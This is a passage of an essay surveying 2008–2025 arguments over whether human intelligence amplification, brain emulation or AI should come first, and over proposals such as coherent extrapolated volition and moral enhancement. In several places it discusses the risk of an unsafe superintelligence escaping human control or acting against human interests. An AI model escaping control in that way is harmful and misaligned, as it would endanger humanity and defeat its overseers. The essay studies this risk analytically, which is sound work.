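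Anissimov said the best brain implants had around 1,000 connections and would need more than 1,000 times as many "to get anywhere interesting." He allowed at least 15 to 20 years for a thousandfold increase, which means one doubling every 18 months to two years. Even then, researchers would have to work out what each neuron does and where it lies in each patient. He did not expect a brain simulation detailed enough to test their theories until sometime between 2050 and 2080. He guessed that both AI and IA might have to wait until the 2060s, the 2070s or later.

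He also thought people wanted IA to come first because so many heroes in films and games have enhanced minds, and he warned that this preference does not affect how hard the engineering is.

"Illegal" is too strong a word, and Anissimov himself went on to describe the field as heavily regulated and expensive. Theodore Berger, for example, had worked for years on an implant to replace part of the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. It passed a test in living tissue in 2004, and Anissimov had heard little of substance since. The law mostly allows implants for sick people, under supervision, and makes it very hard to test them on healthy volunteers who want to be more intelligent.

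AI research was cheap to begin, though the most advanced models now need data centres that cost billions of dollars. A failed training run wastes money rather than risking a life, as a failed implant can. Companies could also sell AI products at each stage to pay for the next. Anissimov was right that AI would come first, though his date for it was almost certainly far too late. Implants are still a long way from raising anyone's intelligence.

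Governments can change the legal obstacles, though, unlike the speed of neurons. A government that licensed implants for healthy volunteers and restricted the training of large AI models would reduce AI's lead over intelligence amplification. The forecast that AI would arrive first has therefore always depended partly on assumptions about politics.

Anissimov didn't want IA to come first, either. He thought that people with enhanced intelligence could keep "a merely human-level morality" and use their abilities for pleasure or even genocide, and he worried about a leader who used the technology to become unassailable. These concerns about people, which are also behind condition 3, are still valid. He thought an AI would have no reason to reject benevolent motives if they made up its whole system of values. But that assumed the AI was "programmed properly", and nobody has learned to program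 motives that way. Developers train them into a network and then have to infer from its behaviour, and from a limited view of its workings, whether the training succeeded.

### The case for starting with a brain

The best argument for amplification is still Vinge's, that it can build on a working intelligence, whereas AI researchers had none to build on in 1993 or 2008. A person also already has a sense of right and wrong. Yudkowsky granted that a nice human has all the moral complexity that an AI's designers would somehow have to supply.

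He answered by comparing improving a brain to enlarging a living bird to the size of a 747, which would be harder than building a 747 from scratch, even though the bird can already fly. An engineer would have to understand flight well enough to redesign the whole animal, and anyone who understood it that well could build the aircraft. Likewise, he thought, nobody could greatly improve a brain without first understanding intelligence, and anyone who understood intelligence could build an AI.

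The second half of that argument has held up poorly. AI companies produced very capable systems by training large networks and seeing what they could do, without any detailed theory of intelligence. This weakens Yudkowsky's reply as much as Vinge's original case, because both rested on the same premise. It might also help the case for amplification, since a geneticist can select for a trait without knowing how it works. In practice, trial and error helped AI far more, because its trials were much quicker and did not directly harm patients.

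Whole brain emulation would also avoid the need to understand how intelligence works. The economist Robin Hanson thought it might well come before AI designed by people, and he and Yudkowsky argued about this in a 2008 online debate, which MIRI later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, considered how sudden an emulation-based takeoff might be. An emulation needs a good enough scan of a brain, good enough models of its cells, and a computer large enough to run them. Engineers can work on all of these step by step without a theory of how the brain as a whole thinks.

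Yudkowsky doubted that enhanced brain emulations would come before AI. A computer that simulates every relevant detail of a brain has to be considerably more powerful than the brain. Researchers would have had detailed scans of working neural circuits for years before scanners were good enough for emulation. And to make the emulated person cleverer, someone would have to understand how the brain's high-level functions produce intelligence. He expected that people with only part of this technology and knowledge would be able to build an AI first. AI has since pulled ahead, and nobody has emulated a human brain, but detailed brain scans contributed little to AI's progress.

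An emulation would also share most of software's advantages over biology, since its operators could speed it up, copy it and restore it from a backup. Chalmers notes that emulated brains on fast hardware, or in large groups, might reach greater-than-human AI much sooner than we could without them. The speed and copying arguments are therefore reasons to expect software to overtake living brains, but they don't show that the software must be an artificial mind rather than a copied human one. *SRG 4*, notes for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists emulation, AI, enhanced people, brain-computer interfaces and better organisations as possible routes, and similarly concludes that most of them probably end in machine superintelligence.

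Yudkowsky said he had no strong confidence that safe AI was easier than augmentation, and that he might change jobs if someone found a technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough. But he refused to stop working on safe AI and wait for cleverer people to take over, because that plan would fail catastrophically if they arrived late.

### The cyborg horse and the Model T

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the case in 2025, in the online material for a book arguing against the development of superintelligence. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* answers no, and compares augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, the year Ford introduced the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody would have built one before the car, or at about the same time, even by starting work two to twenty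 years before the first mass-market car.

They are especially doubtful about brain-computer interfaces. A screen already puts information into the brain quickly, because the visual cortex is good at absorbing words. To do better, an implant would have to connect new knowledge with the beliefs and skills a person already has, and nobody knows the "data format" in which the brain stores them. Keyboards and steering wheels are also hard to improve on for output. If scientists did begin to decode the format, AI researchers might use the partial results before biologists could finish the work. An implant that let someone control ten computers at once would also be little help against an AI that controlled a million.

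Little of this case depends on the million-to-one speed ratio or on a program that edits its own source code, and AI has pulled ahead without either. Events have best supported the more ordinary arguments, that AI methods are easy to extend and that AI experiments are quick, cheap to repeat and easy to undo. Developers then turned each success into a product by copying the software. The brain's fragility mattered little, since hardly anyone got far enough with amplification to run into it.

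The analogy assumes that AI progress is "unrestrained", as Yudkowsky and Soares state at the outset. But people can restrict AI research, and both writers want this. They expect augmentation to lose any race with AI, but still want humanity to pursue it because smarter people might find a way out that today's people have missed.

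## 2009 to 2014: whether smarter people should come before AI

Yudkowsky mostly argued about whether AI or IA would come first. Between 2009 and 2014 a small group of people, most of them on one online forum, argued about which should come first. They worried about existential risks, events that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and wanted to know whether IA would make such events less likely.

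### Cleverer voters

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested looking for ways to make scientists slightly cleverer, since there are so many of them that a small average gain would produce a lot of extra research. Roko (2009), in *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation*, thought cleverer voters would matter even more, and speculated that politics would work much better if the average voter gained about 15 IQ points. The main example was American support for corn ethanol. Plants turn only about 3% of the energy in sunlight into chemical energy, so growing corn for fuel captures very little of it. Roko argued that the policy would have failed at once if the average voter could follow a simple calculation like this.

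One reader replied that most people could work this out from half an hour on Wikipedia but never bother to look it up. That explains ethanol subsidies better than a lack of ability does. A subsidy is worth a lot to each farmer and costs everyone else a little, so farmers have a reason to study the subject and other voters don't. Raising everyone's IQ wouldn't change that, and it would also make lobbyists smarter.

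Roko's other example was charity. The philosopher Toby Ord had calculated that some charities relieve a thousand times as much suffering per dollar as others. Roko guessed that if the average donor's IQ rose from 100 to 140, all the money might go to the best charities and the good done might rise a thousandfold. But a thousandfold rise is possible only if donors now give everything to the worst charities. If they split their money evenly between four charities that do 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units of good per dollar, the average is about 278 units per dollar, and moving everything to the best one multiplies the good done by 3.6. That is still a large gain, but it requires the cleverer donors to want to do the most good.

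In a follow-up, Roko looked for evidence that smarter people believe fewer false things and govern themselves better. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had pointed to work by the psychologist Heiner Rindermann, who compared countries at different times and found that education and cognitive ability did more for later democracy and the rule of law than national income did. Sandberg added that the effects also ran in the other direction. A reader found a similar problem with a study of American states, which had estimated IQ from schoolchildren's reading and mathematics scores. Those scores may be higher in well-governed states because good governments run good schools.

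The psychological evidence was weaker than Roko hoped. Roko cited the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West for the claim that intelligent people avoid many common reasoning errors, while admitting that they might not avoid most of them. But Stanovich and West mainly found that many of the best-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability among the students they tested. One of these was myside bias, the habit of judging evidence by whether it favours your own side. This counts against condition 3, that the tools improve people's moral judgement, because myside bias can easily arise in moral and political arguments. However, students vary less in ability than the whole population, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

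Sandberg's own case relied more on what one person's intelligence does for others. If everyone became 1% smarter, he thought, daily life would hardly change, but the economy might grow by a few per cent and governments might make fewer mistakes. He noticed that this could create a free-rider problem. If a drug has side effects and most of its benefits go to other people, each person would prefer everyone else to take it. This is nearly the opposite of the usual worry, that the rich will buy the drug and pull further ahead. The free-rider problem would make condition 1, the wide spread of IA, harder to meet without public money.

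The futurist Jamais Cascio reached a similar conclusion in a 2009 article in *The Atlantic* without treating AI as much of a danger. Foresight Institute's *Smart Cascio article in Atlantic* summarises his view that people have always built technology that makes them effectively smarter, from writing to Google, and his suspicion that an artificial mind working on its own would be only a narrow tool. If he had been right, nobody would have needed to choose whether smarter people or AI should come first, since people and their tools would have improved together. His suspicion has become hard to defend now that AI agents complete a day or more of skilled work on their own.

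### If more intelligence is dangerous, would less be safer?

One reader raised the obvious objection to Roko's proposal, that smarter people would also be better at making dangerous things, including AI and engineered viruses. The reader thought the protective effect would probably somewhat outweigh the danger, but wasn't sure. Others have kept raising the question with advocates of IA, and TsviBT was still answering it in 2025.

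Another reader asked whether less intelligence would then be good, and said it would be an amazing coincidence if the current level were exactly right. This is the reversal test, which Bostrom and Ord had devised to detect a bias towards the status quo. Someone who objects to both raising and lowering a quantity is claiming that its present value is better than the values on either side. Few values can be best in that sense, so they need to explain why this one is.

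One critic pointed out that societies adapt to the people they have. If everyone became completely truthful overnight, courts and other institutions that expect some lying would stop working properly, even if honesty is good in the long run. This is a reason to make changes gradually, but it doesn't show that today's level is best. A related fear was that cleverer people would build a more elaborate society with more ways to fail. Cascio's article answered that people already depend on farming, cities and trade, which were all once new and would be disastrous to lose.

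Sandberg argued that more intelligence gives people more scope for action, but that few people want to do harm. The worst deliberate disasters, such as genocides, mostly came from whole societies going wrong, not from lone rule-breakers, and cleverer citizens might make such failures rarer. But this argument doesn't cover accidents, and one commenter thought that accidents with AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology were the main danger. The people most likely to cause them would be moderately intelligent, well-meaning and fairly rational, so making more of these people could increase the risk.

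That commenter could pass the reversal test without claiming any coincidence. Someone who believes people are only just becoming clever enough to build dangerous AI can agree that a less intelligent species would be safer from it, and still oppose making people less intelligent for other reasons.

### Wei Dai's two thresholds

In 2011 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had proposed a forerunner of Bitcoin, gave the best early argument for IA-first as a recommendation. It goes roughly as follows:

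1. Humanity will want to build a safe superintelligence sooner or later. Without one, somebody will probably build an unsafe one eventually, or civilisation will collapse.
2. There is some minimum level of intelligence below which the chance of building a safe superintelligence is negligible.
3. People today seem at best barely clever enough to build an unsafe one.
4. It would be surprising if the threshold for building a safe superintelligence were the same as the threshold for building an unsafe one.
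5. People today are therefore probably not clever enough to build a safe one.
6. Humanity should therefore raise its intelligence first, and try to delay all significant AI work until the cleverer people are ready.

Wei Dai preferred to amplify intelligence by using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people with IQs of 180 or above, though drugs, brain surgery and whole brain emulation were also possibilities. He thought that if this went wrong, the future would still be more likely to reflect some human values than if an AI escaped control.

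Step 4 needs the extra premise that anyone who can build a safe superintelligence can also build an unsafe one. Otherwise, the threshold for building a safe one could be the lower of the two. The premise seems right, because a safe superintelligence has to meet every requirement of an unsafe one and also be safe. But it doesn't show how far apart the thresholds are. If the gap is small, today's researchers might close it with another decade of work. If the gap is mostly in something other than intelligence, such as patience or willingness to cooperate, raising IQ may not close it at all.

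Wei Dai also claimed that the risk of building an unsafe AI by accident, plotted against the intelligence of the builders, forms an upside-down U. Builders who aren't clever enough can't make a superintelligence of any kind, and very clever ones can see the danger and avoid it. The risk is greatest in between. The numbers in this table are invented to show how that could work:

| Builders' ability | Chance they build a superintelligence | Chance it is unsafe, if built | Overall chance of an unsafe one | Overall chance of a safe one |
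|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below today's | 10% | 99% | 10% | under 1% |
| Today's | 40% | 90% | 36% | 4% |
| Modest gain | 80% | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Large gain | 90% | 30% | 27% | 63% |

With these figures, a modest gain raises the chance of disaster from 36% to 60%, and a large gain lowers it to 27%. Someone could therefore consistently support strong amplification and oppose weak amplification. Because the risk rises before it falls, delaying AI is also essential to Wei Dai's plan. If a generation of very able children takes two decades to grow up, and weaker methods spread in the meantime, people need some way to avoid building a superintelligence while they are only somewhat smarter than now.

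But the table covers a limited period, and Wei Dai's first step implies that humanity can't go without a superintelligence forever. If somebody builds one eventually, the long-run risk depends on the chance that it is unsafe, which falls from 90% to 75% to 30% as ability rises. A modest gain in ability would then bring superintelligence sooner and somewhat improve the odds that it is safe. This does harm only if people would have used the lost time to improve the odds by more. So the argument against weak amplification depends on condition 2, that there is an interval long enough to be useful, and on people using it. Wei Dai thought the inverted U a safe assumption, but nobody has measured its shape or knows which side of the peak humanity is on.

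He was surprised that so few people argued that AI should come first. An acquaintance, Justin Shovelain, had shown about two dozen people a document arguing for IA-first, and most of them agreed or nearly agreed, though this mainly shows what was popular in a small circle. The best-known opponent was Yudkowsky, who thought that working on safe AI would do no harm if AI turned out to be much harder than IA. Wei Dai replied that it could do harm if an unsafe AI is about as hard to produce as amplified people and a safe one is much harder. A project to build safe AI would then take money and talent away from IA while helping others to build the unsafe kind.

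One suggestion from the discussion was that researchers could concentrate on subjects useful only for safety, which they could do without settling whether smarter people should come before AI. The foundations of ethics and the study of how philosophy makes progress seemed to qualify. Decision theory and the study of how to reason under uncertainty about mathematics were riskier because they might also help people build unsafe AI. Researchers could try to keep that work secret, but the person who made the suggestion expected the work to leak quickly.

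### Muehlhauser's five considerations

Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, was less enthusiastic. In 2013 he wrote a quick list of considerations about the IA route, and gave a tentative verdict on each:

1. *Safe AI may be too hard for today's people.* Perhaps it needs a large team with IQs above 200, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build an unsafe AI by trial and error, given a few more decades and enough computing power. Muehlhauser doubted this. He thought people in the 130 to 170 range could work out how to build a safe AI in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and weren't racing against people doing something easier.
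2. *Safety researchers could keep IA to themselves.* This would speed up their work relative to everyone else's, but he thought it "awfully hard" to arrange. The exception he imagined was a powerful method that also carried a 10% chance of cancer, which a few committed altruists might accept and most AI researchers might not.
3. *IA would spread widely and speed up economic growth and science.* He considered this one of the most important points, and leaned towards thinking it bad.
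4. *IA might make people more rational and better at philosophy.* More of them would then recognise the danger of AI and act sensibly. He doubted that the effect would be large.
5. *IA might make designers' understanding count for more in AI development, compared with hardware and accumulated knowledge.* He owed this idea to Carl Shulman, and thought it was right but too small an effect to change the outcome.

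His estimate of 50 to 150 years was a guess, and it assumed there was no race. Even 50 years from 2013 would be 2063, and many forecasters now expect AGI decades before that. Someone could therefore accept that ordinary geniuses are clever enough and still conclude that they need help or more time.

Muehlhauser thought that if people in that range did fail, the cause would probably be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill. He wasn't confident that either improves predictably with IQ above about 140. He cited Stanovich's research and said he knew too many people with very high IQs who favoured, for example, an AI that maximised Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Random noise scores highest, so an AI with that goal would have no reason to preserve anything people value.

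As a more hopeful sign, Muehlhauser wrote that atheism continues to become more common above an IQ of 140. A reader who followed his link found only a study showing that the most prestigious scientists were less religious than other scientists. Muehlhauser replied that he had other evidence but that collecting it would take hours. Even a proper study of IQ and atheism would have been weak evidence of whether people can reason well about a new moral question. He admitted that nobody really knew how to measure philosophical ability, which remains a problem for anyone who hopes to meet condition 3 by raising IQ.

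A commenter suggested that intelligence and training might work best together. A pill that added 50 IQ points wouldn't by itself make anyone more rational, but people who took it would learn more from a good course in reasoning. MIRI's sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, hoped to develop such a course. On this view, IA helps with condition 3 only if someone also finds out what to teach.

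His worry about growth is less intuitive. A richer world can buy more computers and pay more AI researchers, while solving the safety problem may require a long series of insights that money can't speed up as much. If so, faster growth speeds up AI more than it speeds up safety. Muehlhauser found this conclusion sad, and admitted that good economic news still made him glad until he remembered his own argument. One reader had believed something similar around the 2012 US election and voted accordingly, but after another year's thought had no idea whether growth was good or bad for the distant future. That uncertainty seems justified, since growth may also pay for safety research, and poorer societies could be less patient and less cooperative.

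### Replies about mistakes and moving targets

One commenter thought a team with IQs of 150 might well be able to build a safe AI. Instead of asking about ability, the commenter argued, Muehlhauser should have asked how likely such a team is to be right when it believes it has succeeded, and whether a team with IQs of 200 would be right more often.

An invented example shows why this could matter more than inventiveness. Suppose an ordinary team and an amplified team are equally good at inventing safe designs. One in ten of each team's designs is safe, and both teams always recognise a safe one. The ordinary team also mistakes half of the unsafe designs for safe ones, so out of 100 designs it approves 10 safe and 45 unsafe, and is right about 18% of those it approves. If the amplified team mistakes only 5% of the unsafe designs for safe ones, it approves 10 safe and 4.5 unsafe, and is right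 about 69%. The commenter also expected cleverer people to notice sooner if something went wrong, and to be less likely to lose control of an AI that they had tried to keep limited. This is a better argument for IA than the claim that only superhuman people could solve the problem, though it assumes that IQ helps people to doubt their own work.

Another commenter argued that amplifying people's intelligence would raise the level an AI must reach to surpass them. If people's intelligence rises faster than AI's, an AI that would have been superhuman in 2013 would not impress its makers, who could design a better one faster than it could improve itself. Companies might even lose interest in AI if IA offered better returns.

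An anonymous reply disputed this, arguing that an AI needs a fixed level of ability to begin redesigning itself and that making people smarter wouldn't change that level. The reply put the level somewhere between that of a chimpanzee, which certainly isn't capable enough, and that of an AI researcher in 2013, assuming such a researcher could build an AI that improves itself.

The reply is right about when self-improvement could begin, but the first commenter had a point about what happens next. Whether people can understand an AI, correct it or compete with it depends on how far ahead of them it is, and smarter people would be less far behind. But if an AI improves in months and people improve by raising a new generation, this advantage wouldn't last long.

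One critic of MIRI wanted to use AI to amplify human intelligence. The critic thought AGI was about a decade away with proper funding, and that nobody would have proved it safe by then. The critic proposed giving an imperfectly safe AI the single task of making a chosen group of people smarter, all at about the same rate. The AI would lose points whenever it was more intelligent than they were, and would give little weight to the distant future, leaving that to the people it had improved. Cortese proposed a similar plan the following year.

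Another reader replied that it is easier to make a brain cleverer while damaging its goals than while preserving them. To avoid the damage, the AI would need an exact account of human goals, and supplying one is a large part of the problem of building a safe AI. The plan therefore depends on already having much of the moral framework that the amplified people were supposed to provide. The same reader allowed that a simple drug that raised intelligence without changing people's motives would avoid the difficulty, but nobody has found one.

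### Bostrom on enhancement and emulation

Bostrom brought many of these considerations together in *Superintelligence* (2014). He expected cognitive enhancement to bring AI sooner, because smarter people make faster progress in most fields, but also to put more capable people in charge of it. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the book's arguments published at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes enhancement as dangerous because it could lead to superintelligence, and valuable because it helps people with the control problem, the problem of keeping a superintelligence from acting against human interests. Bostrom's general rule was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but enhancement seems to be both dangerous and protective.

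If enhancement sped up every kind of research equally, AI would arrive earlier, with safety research just as far along as it would otherwise have been. Enhancement helps only if it speeds up safety research more than AI research. It might, because developers can improve AI by buying hardware and trying things out, but they can't learn to control a superintelligence by trial and error if the first error is fatal. Safety therefore depends more on foresight, which enhancement might improve. This is close to the idea Muehlhauser took from Shulman, and it deserves more weight than Muehlhauser gave it.

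How much AI's earlier arrival matters depends on the other dangers humanity faces. Bostrom distinguished state risks, which add up for as long as humanity remains in a vulnerable condition, from step risks, which come from making a particular transition. He thought the state risks of waiting were low compared with the step risk of AI. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, records Kenzi Amodei's objection that other dangers may be worse than he assumed. The objection is that the absence of any visible alien civilisation suggests something usually stops civilisations from spreading through space, and AI is probably not the cause, because a rogue superintelligence would probably spread visibly itself.

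The yearly risk from other dangers matters to anyone who wants to hold AI back until a generation of amplified children has grown up. If those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of one during a 25-year delay is about 2.5%. At 1% a year, it is about 22%, and the amplified adults would need to make AI much safer to justify the delay. Amodei's argument is a weak reason to choose the higher figure, because it relies on guesses about how often life begins and how visible its descendants would be.

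When an interviewer asked Bostrom to weigh the risks of enhancement and AI, he answered that enhancement should not be judged only by its influence on AI development. Afflictor's *Our Progress Might Also Be Different If We Were Smarter* reproduces the exchange.

Bostrom was more doubtful about whole brain emulation. People hoped that emulations would be safer than AI for three reasons, and *Superintelligence 27* sets out his reservations about each. The first was that researchers would understand how an emulation behaves because they know how people behave, but they would know much less about a modified emulation. The second was that emulations would inherit human values, but a copy good enough to do a job might not preserve the person's character, and people are often not very nice anyway. (One member of the reading group suggested emulating elephants, which don't hunt or make war. Another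 answered that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.) The third was that the takeoff might be slower and so easier to control, but a slower takeoff would also give more rival groups time to catch up, which Bostrom thought bad.

Like Yudkowsky, Bostrom saw that partial progress towards emulation might let somebody build an AI first. He thought such a brain-like AI would probably be more dangerous than AI built in other ways.

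Even if emulation succeeded, people or emulations would probably still build AI afterwards, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions instead of one. Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 30% risk of catastrophe, while emulation carries a 15% risk and AI built afterwards carries 20%. The chance of surviving both transitions is 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%. The total risk is therefore 32%, slightly higher than that of going straight to AI, even though each step is safer than the direct route. Emulation first would be the better choice in this example only if the risk from the second transition were below about 18%.

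AI might well be safer if brain emulations came first. Emulations would already be fast and numerous when AI arrived, so AI would have less of an advantage over them, and if they were cleverer than today's people they might be better at the control problem. The group that developed emulation first might also have a long lead, and could build AI without hurrying. Shulman, who was working on a paper about this with Sandberg, pointed out another advantage. If an emulated researcher thinks a thousand times faster than a person, and ordinary factories still take two years to double the power of computers, the researcher experiences 2,000 years between doublings. With so much time to think and so little new hardware, researchers would be more likely to build AI by understanding it than by brute force. But emulations might also speed up computer design, which would reduce this effect.

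Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that the total effect of two transitions was unclear. He thought promoting emulation makes more sense for someone who doubts that ordinary people can solve the control problem, isn't very worried about brain-like AI or a second transition, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. The reading-group notes add that an emulation takeoff might not be slower, and warn against relying on a long chain of detailed arguments, any of which could fail.

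## 2004 to 2020: proposals for settling moral questions before or during a takeoff

Most people who argued about IA and AI agreed that somebody would eventually have to decide what very powerful minds should do. Between 2004 and 2020, a few of them proposed ways to decide. Their proposals differ mainly in who does the moral thinking and how long it takes, and at least one would need hardly any public debate before takeoff.

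### An AI that works out what people would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), asked what a superintelligence should do, assuming somebody had already learned how to give it a goal reliably. He proposed that it work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and then act on the wishes they would share.

The idea starts from the difference between what someone chooses and what they want. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's terms, is box B, because he would ask for B if he knew the facts. CEV would correct everyone's wishes about the future in a similar way:

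1. The AI models each person's mind and works out what they would want if they knew the relevant facts.
2. It works out what they would conclude if they had longer to think and could think better.
3. It takes account of the kind of person they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to stop hating people. A Fred who had managed that would be horrified by the plan, so the AI doesn't count it among Fred's wishes.
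4. It models how people would change one another as they matured together, since nobody forms their values in isolation.
5. It looks for agreement among the results. This isn't a majority vote, because 10% of people with a strong, settled preference can outweigh 60% with a weak, confused one.
6. It asks whether people would want it to use this procedure at all, and replaces the procedure if they wouldn't.

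Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far the AI should trust its results. Spread is how unpredictable a person's wishes turn out to be. Muddle is how far those wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. All three should make the AI more reluctant to act, and much more reluctant to make something happen than to prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. That is a good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with them. If the results were too chaotic to use, the AI should stop safely and visibly.

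CEV needs almost no time for public debate, because the AI predicts where the debate would lead, so it avoids condition 2, the need for a long enough interval. But it assumes that developers can align a superintelligence with a very complicated goal, that the AI can model billions of minds accurately, and that whoever controls it will choose CEV over a goal of their own. Yudkowsky considered the technical problem harder than choosing the goal. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, advises developers not to try CEV with their first superhuman AI. It recommends that they first give an AI a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and treat CEV as something that rival groups could agree in advance to do next.

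To explain why rivals might agree, Yudkowsky imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were building a superintelligence and were sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. Neither side could expect the other to program a rival's values, but each could advise the other to distrust its present beliefs and include everyone in the extrapolation. Both could accept this advice while still expecting the answer to favour their own side. The argument works only for people who think they might be mistaken, and Yudkowsky admitted that it wouldn't persuade someone who simply wants to own the world.

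Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to expect people's extrapolated wishes to agree. People of similar intelligence can have very different ethics, because they had different experiences in a different order and may have started from different assumptions in childhood. Better reasoning might then make them disagree more.

Arbital answers that the AI should act where people agree and leave everything else alone. Nearly everyone would want to avoid destruction by a rogue AI, and nobody needs to agree about pizza toppings. If the AI couldn't find agreement even about survival, its programmers would probably have defined extrapolation badly. This answer works well when people agree or when their disagreement is trivial, but people disagree about many serious moral questions. If they disagree about whether animals have rights, an AI that leaves farmers alone has in effect decided against the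 animals. Arbital's partial answer is that a small group who care strongly about animals could prevail, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for everyone.

Yudkowsky also worried that only 20% of people might turn out to care about fairness. The other 80% could agree that anyone may do anything with their own computers, including creating conscious beings and torturing them, or they could remove the 20% from the procedure. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to write a list of rights into the AI, because he expected at least three of any ten he wrote down to be wrong. He considered adding a "Last Judge", a person who would see the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. But an American in 1800 who saw the United States of 2000 might have rejected it because of interracial marriage, so a judge with the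 power to stop a moral catastrophe could also stop moral progress.

In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note to the Arbital page about a flaw in one version of Bostrom's scheme for combining people's wishes. In that version, delegates bargain over the future on everyone's behalf, and if they fail to agree, a person chosen at random gets control. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants others to suffer. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For everyone else, failing to agree is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly less than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand the whole future in return for not creating hell, and the others would be no worse off accepting than leaving the choice to chance.

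Yudkowsky agreed that this was a fatal flaw, and wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, perhaps including himself, wasn't clever enough to implement CEV. He also doubted that people of ordinary intelligence should attempt it, even with a long time to deliberate. In 2004, when a reader asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead, he had replied that CEV would give people "a breathing space to grow up." His later note suggests that some of that growing up has to happen before anyone implements CEV, which is an argument for recommending that IA come first.

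### Improving people's motives

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu wanted to improve real people, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would improve them only in its predictions. They argued in 2008 that cognitive enhancement without moral enhancement is dangerous, because it speeds up science and so puts destructive technology into more hands. *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (Persson and Savulescu, 2011) restated the argument in reply to the philosopher John Harris.

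For most of our history, people lived in small groups and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu think our moral feelings evolved for those conditions and still suit them. By the middle of the twentieth century, a few governments had nuclear weapons. They wrote that in this century, perhaps millions of people will be able to destroy life on Earth with biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism.

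They also claim that it is much easier to harm people than to help them equally. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but hardly any ever have the chance to save that many lives at once. To save a life, you have to find someone in danger and be able to remove the danger. A life also depends on many conditions, and removing one can end it, while preserving it means keeping nearly all of them in place. The worst case is what they call Ultimate Harm, which makes worthwhile life on this planet impossible forever. Nobody could do a corresponding amount of good, because even someone who kills a madman before he sets off a doomsday machine hasn't protected the world from the next madman or an asteroid.

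One of their supporting arguments is weaker. They say that even if saving a life were as easy as ending one, the rescuer would do less good than the killer does harm, because the rescue is only one of many things the person needs to stay alive. But they also define a benefit as making someone better off than they would have been otherwise. By that definition, someone who rescues a drowning man with forty years left to live gives him those forty years, which is exactly what a murderer would have taken from him at the same moment. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, because it is enough that many people could do enormous harm that nobody could reliably undo.

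The danger grows quickly with the number of people who could cause a global catastrophe. Suppose a million people could each cause one, and each has a one in ten million chance of doing so in any year. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 9.5% a year, and about 63% over a decade. A treatment that halved everyone's individual risk would still leave a 39% chance over the decade. A perfect treatment for 90% of them would reduce the ten-year chance to about 10%, but only if the untreated 10% were no more dangerous than the rest. In practice, the people most likely to do harm would probably be the least likely to volunteer for treatment.

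Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen two dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice, using drugs or genetic changes as well as education. Philosophers have discussed existing drugs such as the hormone oxytocin and SSRI antidepressants as possible starting points, but nobody has a treatment that reliably makes people more moral. If a government made such a treatment compulsory, officials with unimproved motives would have to decide which motives to give everyone else. The plan would also take time, because researchers usually need many years to develop a drug, and genetic changes before birth would take a generation to affect adult behaviour.

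Harris (2011), in *Moral enhancement and freedom*, argued that the only reliable ways to make people more moral, now or in the foreseeable future, are socialisation, education, parental supervision and kinds of cognitive enhancement that improve thinking in general. He expected little from attempts to target moral emotions directly. He worried that a treatment for racism might also weaken family ties, and he doubted that researchers could ever make one precise enough to act on the right aversions.

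If Harris is right, better moral judgement (condition 3) would largely follow from IA. But the research on myside bias suggests that intelligence doesn't improve every part of moral reasoning, and a clever person can use better reasoning to excuse what they already wanted to do. Education may do more, but it had existed for thousands of years before anyone built a nuclear weapon, and Persson and Savulescu think traditional methods are probably not enough.

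Harris also objected that moral enhancement could take away freedom. He placed freedom in the gap between knowing what is good and doing it, and feared that a treatment which closed the gap would leave people unable to do wrong, when they should only be obliged not to. Persson and Savulescu replied that if we can be free even when earlier causes fully determine our choices, a treatment that more often causes us to do what we think is good doesn't make us less free. If freedom instead requires that earlier causes leave our choices partly open, they argued, no treatment could be fully effective, and some freedom would always remain. They added that people with improved motives would still act for reasons, as the most moral people do now. A kind person may find it psychologically impossible to torture a child, but people don't consider them less free for it.

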